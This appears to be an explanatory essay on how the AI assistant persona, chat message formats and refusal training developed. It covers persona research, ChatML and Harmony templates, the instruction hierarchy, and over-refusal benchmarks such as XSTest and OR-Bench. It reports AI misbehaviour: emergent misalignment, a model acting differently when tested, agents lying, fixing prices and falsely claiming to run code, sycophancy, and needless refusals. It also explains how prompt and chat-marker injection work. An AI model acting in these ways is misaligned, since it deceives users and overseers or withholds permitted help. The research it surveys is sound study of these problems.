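The online essay *alignment fine tuning is character writing* describes an informal test that supports the claim about thin descriptions. A model given only a short description of an invented character did not play her well. With the full text of a story about her in the prompt, the model could answer as she would in situations far from the plot. When the description was vague, base models produced crude stereotypes.

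In *Humans Are Voids Too*, Kind (2025) objected that people also play characters, for example when they improvise on stage or speak differently with different groups. The comparison makes the Assistant less strange, but it doesn't affect the argument about where its traits came from.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a related account, which they don't claim as original. In their account, a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, when it learns to predict text. Post-training then selects and refines one of them.

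Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a base model gives a 90 per cent chance that an unknown programmer is honest and a 10 per cent chance that he is a saboteur. Suppose also that an honest programmer leaves a security hole in 1 per cent of his programs, and a saboteur in 50 per cent. After one insecure program, the weights are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for honest and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for saboteur, so the chance of a saboteur rises to 85 per cent. If the user had asked for insecure code, an honest programmer would have written it too, so the chances would hardly have changed.

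Experiments have found this pattern in models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, which began to express wishes to harm people. Models trained on requests that explicitly asked for insecure code did not. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat all post-training as updating of this sort, but this view explains why training on a narrow task can change the whole character.

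They also collected odd remarks that are hard to explain as products of post-training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors". When the researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips, the stock example in writing about AI takeover. Anthropic's training is very unlikely to have rewarded a wish to make paperclips. The model probably took the idea from stories about AI, as nostalgebraist's argument would predict.

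Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI system's behaviour the Assistant character explains. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless maths question and a request for help with mass poisoning. Continuing the user's words rather than the Assistant's, the model made the coin land on the maths question 88 per cent of the time and on the poisoning 1 per cent. Over many variants of this test, the base model usually split its predictions about evenly, so post-training had affected text outside the Assistant's own lines. The Assistant's preferences may have spread to everything the model writes, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own, but the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

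### Finding the Assistant inside a model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character inside three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. In each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five sets of instructions, giving 1,200 answers. They recorded the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) as it wrote, and averaged them into one list of numbers per role. They then calculated the direction in which the roles differed most.

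In all three models, this direction ran from bohemians, bards and ghosts at one end to analysts, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions along it were similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92. When given no role, the models wrote as the Assistant, which lay very near the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the Assistant's average activations minus the average for the other roles.

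To find out where the axis came from, they extracted it from the finished versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and pushed the activations of the corresponding base models along it. The base models then completed "My job is to" more often with supportive jobs such as therapist or consultant, and less often with religious callings. The Assistant therefore seems to inherit a good deal from human professionals, which suggests that the void was less empty than nostalgebraist thought. But both base models date from 2024, when the web was already full of text about ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show what a base model from 2020 would have contained.

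The models could drift out of character. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, requests for help with code or writing kept them near the Assistant's end of the axis, while emotional conversations and discussions of the AI's own nature moved them away from it. Prompts that assigned a harmful persona got harmful answers between 65 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the same questions without the persona.

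As a remedy, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for the activations' position along the axis, which limits how far they can drift from the Assistant:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the minimum. If v has length 1, the position is 3 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 2 units of v. If the position is 6, it changes nothing. In Qwen and Llama this reduced harmful answers to such prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on four tests of ability. (Anthropic's summary for general readers puts the reduction at roughly 50 per cent.)

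Developers give their safety training to the Assistant, so this difference is expected and doesn't show that the Assistant is inherently safer than the other characters. A fair test would give several characters equal training. The same problem arises with Arthur's steam engine, which was neglected while its rival was developed.

### How much earlier text shapes later models

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, liked nostalgebraist's essay *the void* but doubted that writing about misaligned AI does much harm. In a comment on the essay, he suggested that such writing might shift the balance between a good character and a bad one by a couple of bits. Two bits multiply the odds by four, for instance from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000. He thought post-training applies vastly more pressure, enough to overwhelm the effect.

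Post-training can only separate characters that behave differently during it. Suppose one character is honest and another is honest only when tested. If both give the same answers in post-training, they earn the same reward, and the text the model saw earlier in training may determine which one it ends up with.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the most direct test of these claims. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two had ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions and measured how often each model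 picked the misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios matched by synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, which did not erase the difference between them. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary text still picked the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the model with extra documents about good AI. Surprisingly, the model with extra documents about bad AI ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make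 that behaviour easier to remove in post-training, although they also found that some ways of adding the documents did lasting harm.

These effects are large, but the test was a two-option quiz. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so a small model that picks the wrong action 45 per cent of the time may have no settled tendency. The post-training data also dealt mainly with misuse and offensive content, so a company that trained directly against power-seeking might remove more of the difference. Hubinger could still be right about the largest models.

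Tice and colleagues added text about AI systems, not conversations with them, so they didn't measure how much one assistant's transcripts affect the next assistant's behavior. Models sometimes give the name of a rival's product as their own, which suggests that there is some effect. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that it adds type hints, a kind of label, to Python code only when someone is testing it. The model then did this when it was told, or could infer, that it was in a test. Text about a model can therefore change a specific habit, but how much ordinary transcripts contribute is still unclear.

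### A fuller character

In late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values, which he called the soul document. Simon Willison (2026) reported that Amanda Askell, the first author of the 2021 paper, had confirmed that Anthropic used the document in training. Anthropic published Claude's new constitution early in 2026. Marks and colleagues describe the constitution as partly an attempt to create a new kind of AI character, because fiction has few examples of traits such as being comfortable with shutdown or working alongside many copies of oneself.

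Five years after choosing three memorable words, Anthropic was addressing the shortage that nostalgebraist had complained about. This revises the default, since Claude is still an assistant that answers a user. The revision has not made the character reliable everywhere. Willison quotes figures that Anthropic released in 2026, in which Claude was sycophantic in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships, subjects close to those on which Lu's models drifted.

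Agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software with little supervision, keep some of the character's human traits, but its helpfulness and honesty are less dependable. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on a MacBook of its own, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as if panicking while playing Pokémon and made worse decisions when it did. When told to maximise the profits of a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations.

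Lu and colleagues found that coding conversations kept models in character, but those conversations had a user at every turn, which an agent working alone wouldn't have. Marks and colleagues think that much more reinforcement learning could produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't belong to any character. They hadn't noticed this during 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training, though this was their impression rather than something they measured.

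### Alternatives to the Assistant

The simplest alternative is to use a base model as it is. Nous Research's *The Instruct Monomyth*, an essay from a developer of open models, argues that a base model can simulate a huge range of human writing and that further training prunes this range. That loss could matter a great deal to a novelist. But OpenAI's labellers had preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a good prompt, so the base model was tested fairly on everyday requests and did worse.

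Companion and role-play products were a stronger alternative, because they also gave people someone to talk to. Replika had offered an artificial friend since 2017, and Character.AI opened its invented characters to the public shortly before ChatGPT came out. Both products continued to attract users afterwards. Companions and assistants could coexist because they did different jobs, like the ring and the mule in cotton spinning.

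Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, proposed a more radical alternative in 2025. His "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. It was a research plan when he published it, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so the companies that copied ChatGPT could not have rejected a working version.

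There is a strong case that the assistant role won because people wanted it. Before ChatGPT existed, AI Dungeon's players turned an adventure game into an assistant without any company urging them to. The case is weaker for the assistant's personality. Anthropic chose its three aims without comparing them with a fuller description, although its 4,600-word prompt had room for one. A more detailed character was therefore feasible in 2021, but nobody had shown that it would work better, so choosing the simpler one wasn't an avoidable error in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense.

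Developers can also change the personality with fairly little training and little loss of ability. In Tice's experiments, adding documents about good AI during only the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit, and the method lowered average performance on tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points. If that holds for larger models, the personality is not locked in, because a developer can overcome much of what its model learned about assistants from the web.

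The assistant role would be harder to give up. Users expect a model to answer them, and a developer that wanted something else would have to replace most of its training examples and its instructions to labellers. According to Marks and colleagues, essentially all post-training for AI assistants consists of dialogues between a user and the Assistant, so even a developer that rewrites the character from scratch usually starts with this two-speaker format.

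## The system, user and assistant message format

A company that builds a product on a chat model sends the model a conversation as a list of messages. Each message has a role, usually "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person's words and "assistant" for the model's replies. Nearly every language model provider accepts some version of this message format.

A chat model continues a sequence of tokens, just as a base model does, so software has to turn the list of messages into one continuous text. The rule it follows is called a chat template. This is explained in *Chat templates* by Hugging Face, which runs the largest online collection of open-weight models (models anyone can download). Developers largely agree on the list format, but their templates differ, so the two should be judged separately.

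### One conversation in two templates

Suppose the list has two messages. The system message tells the model to answer as concisely as possible, and the user message asks what 2 + 2 is. OpenAI has published two templates that could format this list. The older one, ChatML (Chat Markup Language), dates from March 2023. *openai's chat markup language*, by the GitHub user edwardzjl (2023), preserves a copy of OpenAI's description. The newer one, Harmony, came out in 2025 with the company's open-weight gpt-oss models, and OpenAI publishes a full guide to it.

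| Part of the text | ChatML | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction | Nothing | A system message giving the model's name, the date, how hard to reason and the available channels |
| The instruction | Opening marker, the word "system", a new line, the instruction, closing marker | Opening marker, the word "developer", a marker that ends the header, the title "Instructions", the instruction, closing marker |
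| The question | Opening marker, the word "user", a new line, the question, closing marker | Opening marker, the word "user", a marker that ends the header, the question, closing marker |
| The cue to reply | Opening marker, the word "assistant" | The same |
| What the model writes | The answer and a closing marker | Its reasoning in a channel called "analysis", then the answer in a channel called "final" |

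Both texts end at the start of an assistant message, which the model completes, much as base models completed the transcripts in AI Dungeon.

Each marker is a special token with its own number in the model's vocabulary, and properly written software never converts a user's typing into one. If the software instead joins everything as plain text before converting it to tokens, a user could type the marker that closes a message, followed by the one that opens a system message, and forge an instruction. OpenAI's description of ChatML compared this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form.

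Harmony also moves the developer's system message into a "developer" message and uses the system message for OpenAI's own settings. OpenAI advises against showing users the analysis channel, which contains the model's reasoning, because it did not train that reasoning to the same safety standards as the model's answers. When the user asks another question, the software normally deletes the earlier reasoning from the model's input. It keeps the reasoning if the model was in the middle of using a tool, because the model needs it to continue.

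### A format that came with a cheaper model

OpenAI's first API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another) took a piece of text and returned a continuation. Its successor, Chat Completions, took a list of messages. OpenAI had little time to compare designs for Chat Completions, which it built in a single weekend, according to *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025).

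OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* announced the new interface alongside GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost a tenth as much as OpenAI's existing GPT-3.5 models. Microsoft, which also sold access to OpenAI's models, said in *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* that the chat interface was the only way to use GPT-4. Developers who wanted the cheapest model or the strongest one therefore had to use the message format. Their rapid move to it is weak evidence that they preferred it, although ready-made roles did make chat products easier to build.

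The day after the launch, Rickard (2023) predicted in *ChatML and the ChatGPT API* that ChatML would create lock-in, which he thought plain text could not do. He also mentioned that some companies could already redirect a program's OpenAI requests to another model by changing one line of code. Such redirection turned out to work for messages too.

OpenAI documented ChatML for only about five months. By August 2023 it had announced that it would stop describing changes to the format, according to *Chat Templates*, an article in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum. It later removed the description from its Python library. When a forum user asked when an update would appear, an OpenAI employee said the company had no current plans to publish one.

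Developers of open-weight models adopted ChatML. Some had been labelling speakers "User" and "Bot", while others put bracketed tags around each message. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023) observed that none of these formats was obviously best, and that it was too late to impose one standard because developers had already trained important models on different formats. It recommended ChatML for new models, partly because it was the closest thing to a standard and partly because it writes the role as ordinary text, so a developer can add a new role without adding a new marker.

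*ChatMLTemplate*, a documentation page for the programming library PyTorch, now calls ChatML the default template for Hugging Face models. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* shows that Alibaba's Qwen3 uses the same markers. The spelling of these markers is arbitrary, so developers who share it must have copied it.

Hugging Face also made the remaining differences easier for developers to handle. It began storing each model's template alongside the model, as a small program that converts any list of messages into the right text. Its engineers had considered a simpler system with a fixed prefix and suffix for each role, but several models would have needed awkward workarounds. Stored templates let a developer send the same list to many models without knowing each one's format. They also gave model makers less reason to agree on a common template.

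### Compatible endpoints

The list spread by a different route, as rival providers built endpoints (the web addresses to which programs send requests) that accepted requests written for OpenAI's. A customer could then try another model without rewriting much code. By March 2025, when OpenAI announced a successor to Chat Completions, others had cloned the original so widely that Willison (2025), in *OpenAI API*, called it an ad-hoc standard.

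Anthropic and Google also kept their own formats. LLM-Rosetta's *API Standards*, the documentation for a program that converts between formats, describes the differences. OpenAI's chat interface puts standing instructions in a message, while Anthropic and Google give them a separate field. Google calls the assistant's role "model". OpenAI gives tool results their own role, but the other two companies put them in the user's turn.

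Converting a conversation from one format to another can change its meaning. Anthropic accepts OpenAI-style requests but, according to its *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, gathers all system messages into one field at the top. An instruction that a developer added halfway through the conversation then reads as if it had applied from the beginning. Providers that follow OpenAI's format also handle newer features differently. *Standardized Reasoning Content*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, found that Ollama returned a model's reasoning in a field called "thinking" and Groq in one called "reasoning".

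Copying explains why other endpoints are compatible with Chat Completions, but it may not explain why the format alternates between two speakers. Anthropic's 2021 prompt used that alternation well before Chat Completions existed. The field names and markers are the parts most likely to be accidents of history.

### What leaving costs

A former OpenAI employee quoted in Asimov's Addendum said that much of the code written since ChatGPT assumes chat messages. The work needed to replace them depends on the product. According to OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API*, developers have to change the endpoint, read the output differently and decide where to store the conversation. If a program handles only text and uses no tools, they can keep its list of messages unchanged. If it uses tools, they also have to describe the tools differently and match each result to the call that produced it.

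Templates present a different problem, because a model learns its template in training. Text in the wrong format produces worse answers but no error message. Asimov's Addendum reports that Meta's Llama 2 scored 53.1 per cent with its template and 46.29 per cent without it. The article takes these figures from a table without naming the test or who ran it. They also measure the effect of omitting the template, which may differ from the effect of using a wrong one, so they show only that the drop in performance can be noticeable.

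That loss affects people who use a finished model with the wrong template. A developer training its next model can choose a new template with little extra effort, as OpenAI did with Harmony, if it trains the model on examples in the new format and tells people how to use it.

Even a correct template can be expensive if customers don't know how it works. Providers save their computations for text they have already processed and may charge a tenth of the usual price when it appears again, but only if everything before it is unchanged. Harmony puts the reasoning effort setting at the top, so if a customer changes it 120,000 tokens into a conversation, the provider must reprocess all of them, and the charge for them can rise tenfold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced that users of GPT-6 Astra could change the setting partway through a conversation and keep the saved computations.

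### Roles as ranks of authority

OpenAI's description of ChatML gave the format a safety purpose from the start. Labels would show the model where each piece of text came from, which offered a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve" prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a command in a web page to forward the user's emails. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that it had trained its models on only a few system messages, so user messages influenced their output much more.

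In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy. They generated examples in which a message of lower rank contradicted one of higher rank, and trained a model to obey the higher. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, set out the ranks:

platform > developer > user > tool

Platform messages come from OpenAI. If a developer tells a homework tutor not to give away answers and a student asks for one, the developer's instruction takes priority. Tool results rank lowest, and by default the model should treat any instructions in them as information. The same rule applies to quotations and attached files in any message. Harmony calls the top rank "system" and places the assistant's own earlier messages between user and tool.

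In 2023 a message's role identified the speaker, and by 2024 it also determined whom the model should obey. It was sensible to reuse labels that developers already supplied, but they were an imperfect fit. The *Model Spec* described the user role partly as a catch-all for data that a developer wants to give the model. A customer's request and a stranger's document can therefore have the same rank, unless the developer puts the document in quotation marks or a data format. Anthropic and Google place tool results in the user's turn, so their models have to use the labels on blocks within the turn to distinguish those results from the user's own words.

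Models also follow the ranks only because they are trained to. Programmers largely stopped SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. A language model receives its instructions and a stranger's web page as one sequence, and nothing in the usual network design prevents it from following instructions in the page.

Tests in 2025 and 2026 have generally found that models follow the higher-ranked message in many simple conflicts, but not dependably. Attackers who can reword an injection after each failure have beaten many defences that looked strong against a fixed list of attacks. Labels and training make attacks harder but haven't fulfilled OpenAI's 2023 hope that they would solve the problem.

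Researchers have proposed firmer ways to separate instructions from data. One approach changes the network's input so that every token carries a signal marking it as instruction or data. An attacker's wording can't alter this signal, though the model still has to learn to follow it. Another approach enforces the separation outside the network. One model plans from the user's request alone, a second reads the untrusted material but cannot act, and ordinary software controls what passes between them. This gives stronger guarantees, but it suits tasks that a model can plan in advance. An agent that must read an email to find out what to do next is much harder to protect this way.

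### Messages and agents

Chat Completions is better suited to conversations than to agents. A single message can contain both text and a tool call without showing which came first, and the model's reasoning disappears between requests. OpenAI's Responses API, released in March 2025, instead returns an ordered list of items, each of which can be a message, a piece of reasoning, a tool call or a tool's result.

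Coffey and Mital report that GPT-5 scored 5 per cent better through Responses on TAUBench, a test of tool use, because it kept its reasoning, and that Responses made 40 to 80 per cent better use of saved computations. Both figures come from OpenAI, which wanted developers to adopt the product. Goedecke, in *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API*, argues that the interface exists to help OpenAI hide its models' reasoning. Coffey and Mital partly confirm this by naming competitive risk, along with harmful content, as a reason for hiding it. A provider willing to show the reasoning could let customers send it back with the next request, so some of the advantage comes from OpenAI's secrecy rather than from a fault in the message list.

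OpenAI launched an earlier replacement for Chat Completions, the Assistants API, in late 2023. It added tools that Chat Completions lacked, but Coffey and Mital write that it never achieved mass adoption because its design was limiting and hard to adopt by comparison. OpenAI closed it in August 2026. Responses accepts old-style messages as one kind of item, so it is easier to switch to.

In January 2026 OpenAI and several partners published Open Responses, an open specification based on the new interface. Its listed backers include Nvidia, AWS and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic or Google. Willison (2026) wrote in *Open Responses* that he had hoped for a standard based on Chat Completions because so many products had copied it, though he accepted that the newer design suits reasoning models. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* noted that competitors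 would have to adapt to OpenAI's approach if the specification succeeded. By March, vLLM (2026), a popular program for running open models, had added Responses endpoints.

The older Chat Completions format is still in use. Hugging Face's *Open Responses* (2026) acknowledged that much of the ecosystem still relied on it, even though agents now accounted for most model use. OpenAI recommends Responses for new projects but released GPT-6.1 Terra through both interfaces in October 2026. GPT-6 Astra can use tools only through Responses, which puts some pressure on customers to switch.

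### A standard that spread faster

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives AI applications a common way to connect to outside tools and data. Connecting 20 applications to 50 tools might otherwise take 1,000 separate connectors, but with MCP each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 70. OpenAI supported the protocol within a year, even though Anthropic is a direct competitor.

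In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the non-profit Linux Foundation, which looks after shared software. Willison (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, lists eight founding members at the top level of $350,000, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The new foundation has been working out formal rules for changing the protocol. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped documenting ChatML while other developers were still adopting it.

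Companies could add MCP without giving anything up or retraining a model on a new template. That explains its early spread better than neutral ownership, which came later. MCP's success shows that AI companies will adopt a rival's format when doing so is easy, but not that its design was the best available. MCP tools return their results as text for the model to read, so MCP leaves the problem of prompt injection unchanged.

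### How far the format is locked in

Developers can still change templates. They have trained models on several, nobody has shown that one is best, and OpenAI replaced its own when it needed a template that could do more. ChatML is common among open-weight models in large part because it was public at the right moment, but Hugging Face lets developers store a template with each model, so a developer who designs a better one can use it.

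The list of messages is closer to lock-in because it has increasing returns, with programs and providers each giving the other a reason to keep using it. OpenAI's customers are slowly moving to a better interface, but the replacement had to accept their old messages, and OpenAI had to keep the old interface running. Converters and compatible endpoints still keep the work of switching moderate for simple products.

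The original choice involved no obvious avoidable error. A list of messages was a reasonable design for chat, and the Responses API addressed needs that mostly arose later, with reasoning models and agents. The strongest objection to the format is its security. OpenAI knew about prompt injection in 2023, and database engineers already knew the general remedy, which is to separate instructions from data, but nobody had a version that would have kept language models as useful. Companies have since given agents access to email, files and payments while relying partly on role labels to determine whose instructions the agents follow. If someone finds a workable separation, it may require changes to the neural network, the interface and the products built on them, which would take much more work than adopting a new template.

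## Refusing harmful requests

Role labels help a model work out whose instructions to follow, but that person may still ask for something dangerous. Most developers therefore use refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests that the developer judges harmful. A model could also avoid doing harm by explaining the danger, answering the harmless part of the question or suggesting a safer plan. Anthropic's early training data rewarded declining more than any of these alternatives, though its researchers hadn't intended that.

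### How harmlessness came to mean declining

The goal of making an assistant helpful, honest and harmless doesn't settle what it should do when someone asks for help with a crime. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, decide what counted as harmful. The workers chatted with 52-billion-parameter models. At each turn they chose one of two replies, and the conversation continued from there.

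Some workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. Others did red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. They tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two, and training then rewarded the other reply. Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons of the first kind and 44,000 of the second.

Picking the worse reply let red-teamers test how harmful a model's replies could get, but it also made every conversation more harmful as it went on. After the first turn, the data contained hardly any examples of a good response to a harmful request, so the reward model could learn what to avoid but not what to do instead. Bai and colleagues thought that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score. To give that reply, a model only has to learn to recognise harmful requests, which is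 easier than learning to be helpful.

Many early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and they partly corrected this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

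Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted in the data. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained only on harmlessness did equally badly at picking the more helpful one. The conflict was smaller in larger reward models. When the team gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5 per cent in the largest one.

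The assistant trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was still very helpful, and *Constitutional AI* (2022) later described it as "significantly more harmless" than one trained on helpfulness alone. Crowdworkers preferred its replies to those of professional writers about 57 per cent of the time. The experiment compared assistants trained with and without harmlessness data, but it didn't compare refusals with other safe replies.

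Bai and colleagues already thought a better reply would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, a skill they called "hostage negotiation". To teach the model this skill, they planned to have workers choose the best reply instead of the worst, and they advised other developers to do the same. But in early versions of the experiment, having to provoke harm while picking the least harmful reply had confused some workers, who often made mistakes.

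### Safe requests that look harmful

A model that recognises harmful requests by their surface features will also refuse harmless ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures this with 250 safe questions that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful questions for contrast. For example, a safe question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program) is paired with a harmful one about killing a person. The researchers read every answer themselves and counted those that mixed refusing with helping as partial refusals.

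| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Safe questions partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with Meta's default instructions | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, without them | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, with safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Mistral 7B refused almost no safe requests, but it also complied with the most dangerous requests. GPT-4 had the best balance, refusing all but one of the harmful questions. Its mistakes were mostly on questions about the private details of fictional people, such as James Bond's social security number. With Meta's instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that placed violent words in a safe setting such as a video game.

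Röttger and colleagues blamed refusals of harmless requests on an excessive sensitivity to particular words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers a fuller explanation. Harmful requests in the training data also contain harmless material, such as ordinary events and pleas for help, and models learn to treat this material as a reason to refuse. When the researchers reworded the harmless phrases to look less like the original requests, models refused them less often.

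*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test, built because newer models could answer nearly all of the XSTest questions. One language model wrote harmful requests and turned them into harmless ones that other models might still refuse. Three models then voted on which were safe. Claude 2.1 refused 73 per cent of the resulting 80,000 prompts, and an early GPT-3.5 refused 49 per cent.

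The researchers also picked out about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8 per cent of this harder set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43.8 per cent and GPT-4o 6.7 per cent. Choosing prompts this way inflates the rates, so they are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often a user would meet a needless refusal.

Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two rankings across 32 models. Most developers had reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other. Over three releases, GPT-3.5's refusal rate on the harder set of harmless requests fell from 57.4 to 12.7 per cent, but the last release refused only 62 per cent of harmful requests.

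Companies' own tests now show much lower rates of over-refusal. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08 per cent of harmless requests and Opus 4 refused 0.05 per cent. In July 2026 it described over-refusal by Claude Opus 5 as among the lowest of any recent model. The trade-off remains, though. On cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 declined malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also declined more legitimate ones. The 0.08 per cent figure also can't be compared with the OR-Bench figures because, as *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) warns, such results depend heavily on the prompts and on who judges the answers.

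Researchers also found in 2023 and 2024 that later training can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even when the new training data is harmless and nobody intends to make the model less safe. The knowledge needed to answer those requests remains in the network. This weakness matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can train further, and for companies that let customers adapt their models.

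### Training on written policies

Anthropic's crowdworkers judged harm by intuition and agreed with its researchers only about 63 per cent of the time. A written policy gives everyone the same standard. OpenAI's version of this idea, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about the policy before it answers. OpenAI used it for its reasoning models o1 and o3.

Each training request belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, and each category has a specification that describes safe and unsafe answers. A model receives a request and the specification, works through the rules and writes an answer. A second model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the request, the reasoning and the answer, but not the specification, so the finished model has to recall the rules itself. Anthropic had done something similar in 2021 when it trained a model to behave as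 if a long prompt were always present.

Deliberative alignment made refusals better informed, but the model still had to either comply or refuse. That choice works badly for dual-use requests, which may serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the electrical specifications needed to set off small pyrotechnic charges from a distance. Either a fireworks crew or someone building a bomb might need them.

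OpenAI's o3 worked out the full specifications when the request read like an engineering problem. When the researchers reworded the request to sound slightly more suspicious but sought the same information, o3 flatly refused. Its response depended on the user's apparent intent, which is easy to disguise, and too little on what the answer would make possible.

### Scoring the answer

OpenAI's replacement, which it calls safe-completions, judges the answer. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores an answer's safety, s, and another scores its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The final reward is their product:

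reward = h × s

An answer that severely violates the policy gets a safety score of 0, so it earns nothing however useful it is. Minor violations score between 0 and the maximum. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by giving good reasons for declining and suggesting useful alternatives.

The table applies both schemes to three possible answers to the fireworks request. The scores are invented, and the simplified refusal scheme gives a reward of 1 for the correct choice and 0 for the wrong one. The third answer resembles GPT-5's, which withheld the figures, referred the user to professional standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit model with symbols in place of numbers.

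| Answer | Refusal scheme, if the request counts as harmless | Refusal scheme, if it counts as harmful | Safe-completions (h × s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1 | 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Standards, data sources and a circuit model without numbers | 0 | 1 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |

Under the refusal scheme, an answer's score depends on how the developer classifies the request. If the request is classified as harmful, the third answer scores no higher than a flat refusal, so training does not favor the more useful reply. With safe-completions, the third answer scores highest whatever the user's intent.

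Multiplying the scores can still favor a slightly unsafe answer. If a fourth answer revealed slightly too much and scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, its reward would be 0.63, a little more than the 0.6 for the fully safe answer. How often this happens depends on how much the safety model lowers the score for minor violations.

OpenAI also changed the policy that the scores are based on. The test for illicit behaviour used to be whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing. It is now whether the answer would make wrongdoing materially easier, so a model can describe in broad terms how car thieves operate.

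### OpenAI's comparison

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, differing only in safety training. Each wrote four answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and another model graded them. The safe-completions version gave safer answers to dual-use requests and was about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers were rated slightly more helpful than the other version's on harmless and dual-use requests, and more than a point higher on malicious ones, on a scale from 1 to 4.

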